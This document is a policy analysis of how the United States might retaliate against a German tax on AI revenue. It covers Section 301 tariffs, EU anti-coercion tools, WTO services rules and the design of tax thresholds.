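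An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) observed that Trump does not carry out many of his threats, and so far he has not carried out this one. Austria, France, Italy and Spain still collect their digital taxes, yet in November the administration proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, in line with the agreed ceiling, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). The threat could also apply only to countries that introduce a tax from now on, in which case Germany would be more exposed than France, even if its tax were narrower.

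### Tariff powers after the court rulings

Trump could not lawfully impose the 100 percent tariff as fast as he promised. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA, an emergency powers law he had used for most of his country tariffs, did not authorise them. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reports that USTR planned to use Section 301 cases to pursue many of the same aims. Almazora reports that federal courts cut back the tariff programme twice in 2026.

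| Legal basis | Main limit | Use against a German AI tax |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | The Supreme Court has ruled out tariffs | None |
| Section 122 | 15%, and 150 days without Congress | Poor, as it is meant for balance-of-payments problems |
| Section 232 | National security, by product | Possible pressure on cars, but no obvious link to AI |
| Section 301 | Investigation first, with no fixed maximum rate | The obvious choice |

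After the ruling, the administration imposed a temporary 10 percent surcharge on nearly all imports, according to the law firm Dorsey. JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* explains that the Section 122 surcharge gave USTR time to prepare longer-lasting tariffs under Section 301. A federal appeals court had upheld large Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in September 2025.

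The court rulings have therefore made tariffs slower to impose but harder to challenge. A German government would get several months' warning and a chance to negotiate, but it could not count on judges to overturn the tariffs.

### The new Section 301 cases

In March 2026 the Trump administration was planning trade investigations that would cover digital services taxes, among other subjects, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Officials Set to Announce New Trade Probes in Tariff Push* (2026). Hubacker (2026) reports in *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* that in April the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he had draft actions ready on digital trade barriers in several countries if negotiations failed.

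The cases that followed mostly concerned other matters:

- The EU faces the excess capacity case and another, covering 60 economies, over goods made with forced labour.
- Germany has had a case of its own since 18 June, over low prices for new medicines, according to Xinhua's *U.S. launches Section 301 investigation against Germany* (2026).
- Trump announced a further case against the EU on 24 July over fines on technology companies, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports. The trigger was a fine of 890 million euros on Google, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*.
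- In June USTR ruled against Brazil, partly over its policies on digital trade and electronic payments, according to the trade blog Textiles and Trade's *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation* (2026).

The medicines case shows that USTR is willing to single out Germany for a national policy. It can do so even though Germany is in the EU's customs union, because American customs officers charge duties by country of origin.

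The November findings on excess capacity also show how little USTR needs to prove. USTR (2026) called the practices of 14 economies unreasonable without also calling them discriminatory. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the proposed tariffs will hurt efforts to reduce global excess capacity. The remedy therefore need not fit the complaint very well. The administration might try to raise these tariffs in response to a digital tax, though importers would surely sue because such a tax is unrelated to excess capacity.

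### Whether the midterm elections reduced the risk

Siegfried Mureșan, quoted in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, thinks the midterm results made American trade threats less likely. His view has some merit, because tariffs raise prices for American shoppers and a president whose party has just lost votes has reason to avoid that.

The US administration proposed its new tariffs on the EU after the elections, and the State Department rejected any EU-wide digital services tax as António Costa's proposal came before the leaders in Brussels. Kitson (2026) reports in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* that 11 trade associations representing technology companies also warned of aggressive retaliation.

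Trump also does not need Congress for a Section 301 tariff. A hostile Congress could pass a law to stop one, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Democrats might not want to stop a tariff over digital taxes anyway. Biden's administration prepared such tariffs in 2021 and opened a formal dispute with Canada over its digital tax in 2024. The elections may have made Trump more careful about broad tariffs, but they probably did little to change American opposition to digital taxes.

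### Germany's exposure

Germany exported about 161 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024, more than to any other country, and just under 150 billion in 2025. Cars, machinery and medicines are the largest groups. A 3 percent AI revenue tax might raise about 100 million dollars a year, or roughly 90 million euros. The table compares three American responses, assuming exports stay at 150 billion euros.

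| American response | German exports affected | Additional duty per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on enough goods to match the tax | €0.36 billion | €90 million |
| 5 percentage points more on all goods | €150 billion | €7.5 billion |
| 100% on all goods instead of 15% | €150 billion | €127.5 billion |

The last figure is only theoretical, because most of the trade would stop. The first scenario resembles the targeted tariffs of 2020 and 2021 and would affect about 0.2 percent of German exports to the United States. That would be manageable for Germany as a whole, but perhaps not for the soap or handbag makers on the list.

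American importers pay the duty, so Germany loses indirectly, when its exporters cut their prices or sell less. If exporters absorbed a fifth of the 7.5 billion euros in duty in the middle case, they would lose 1.5 billion a year, nearly 17 times what the tax raised. A 6 percent chance of such a tariff would make the expected loss as large as the tax receipts.

For Wolfram Weimer's platform levy, which might raise 1.2 billion euros, the same calculation gives 80 percent. Trump made no distinction by tax rate or revenue in his threat of June 2026, though a larger tax might provoke a harsher response. If he meant the threat, a small AI revenue tax is the worst choice, because Germany would take the full risk for very little money.

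A common EU tax would spread the risk of American retaliation, though not evenly. Germany accounts for about 30 percent of the EU's goods exports to the United States but only about 24 percent of the EU's economic output, so its share of the burden from a uniform tariff would exceed its share of the savings on EU budget contributions. Still, an American government would have to retaliate against the whole EU and face the resulting higher prices and counter-tariffs, whereas it could respond to a national German tax by targeting Germany alone.

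### How the EU could respond

The EU can retaliate with tariffs, and since December 2023 it has also had the anti-coercion instrument. This regulation applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. A tariff meant to make Germany repeal a tax would be a clear example.

The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. Member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether the measure is coercion, and the Commission must try to negotiate before it retaliates. The Commission can restrict imports, services, investment, access to public contracts or intellectual property protection. In April 2025 Ursula von der Leyen raised the possibility of countermeasures, which Fortune (2025) said could include levies on services and the first use of the instrument.

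The decision on coercion requires a qualified majority of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population, which is far easier to reach than the unanimity needed for an EU tax. Kitson names Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland as reluctant about Costa's proposal. Together they have less than a tenth of the EU's population, so they could veto the tax but could not by themselves block a response to American tariffs.

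The instrument is meant to deter, but its threat is weakened because in some areas the EU has more to lose from a long dispute than the United States does. European companies depend on American cloud services and AI models, and several governments depend on American weapons. Those governments might well prefer to give up a German tax worth 90 million euros. Before it legislates, Germany should find out whether the other member states would defend the tax. The Commission's retreat in July 2025 suggests that they might not.

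### WTO rules on services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, also limits what Germany can do. Germany must treat foreign services no less favourably than similar domestic ones in sectors where the EU has made commitments, including computer services. WTO judges consider a measure's effect on competition as well as its wording, so a tax threshold that applied to OpenAI but spared a comparable German rival could be a violation.

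The treaty has an exception for measures that ensure the fair or effective collection of direct taxes, meaning taxes on income or capital. To keep an AI revenue tax outside its tax treaties, Germany would argue that it is not a tax on income, so it could hardly claim this exception. Its better defence is that the threshold depends on size and applies to SAP as well.

WTO law normally bars the United States from imposing tariffs above the levels it has promised, and in 2020 a WTO panel ruled against its Section 301 tariffs on China. The ruling never took effect because the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Germany could therefore comply fully with WTO law and still face American tariffs.

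### Whether taxing European AI companies would help

An AI revenue tax with a low threshold would reach Mistral and perhaps Black Forest Labs, as well as OpenAI and Google. Taxing Europe's own AI companies, which Cornelißen objects to, would weaken the claim of discrimination and help defend the tax in a WTO dispute or an EU court.

Taxing German and foreign companies alike would not protect Germany from Section 301. American companies would still pay most of the tax because they make most of the sales, and the US Trade Representative could call a revenue tax unreasonable even if every seller owed it. In February 2025 Trump listed VAT among the foreign taxes he considered unfair, although German and American sellers owe it on the same terms.

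Ministers' statements would also count as evidence. USTR quoted French politicians in its case against France, and it could use Weimer's remarks about American technology companies against Germany. Wildberger's statement that Germany must tax the extremely high revenue from AI is safer because it doesn't single out companies by nationality.

A low threshold would also hurt smaller European companies. A European developer with 20 million euros of German sales would owe 600,000 euros a year at 3 percent, even if it was making a loss. A tax-free allowance of 25 million euros for every company, on the British model, would exempt that developer and also reduce the tax on its American competitors. USTR would probably object to that too, but Germany could defend such a tax before the WTO and the EU courts, and it would not harm the companies Wildberger wants to encourage.
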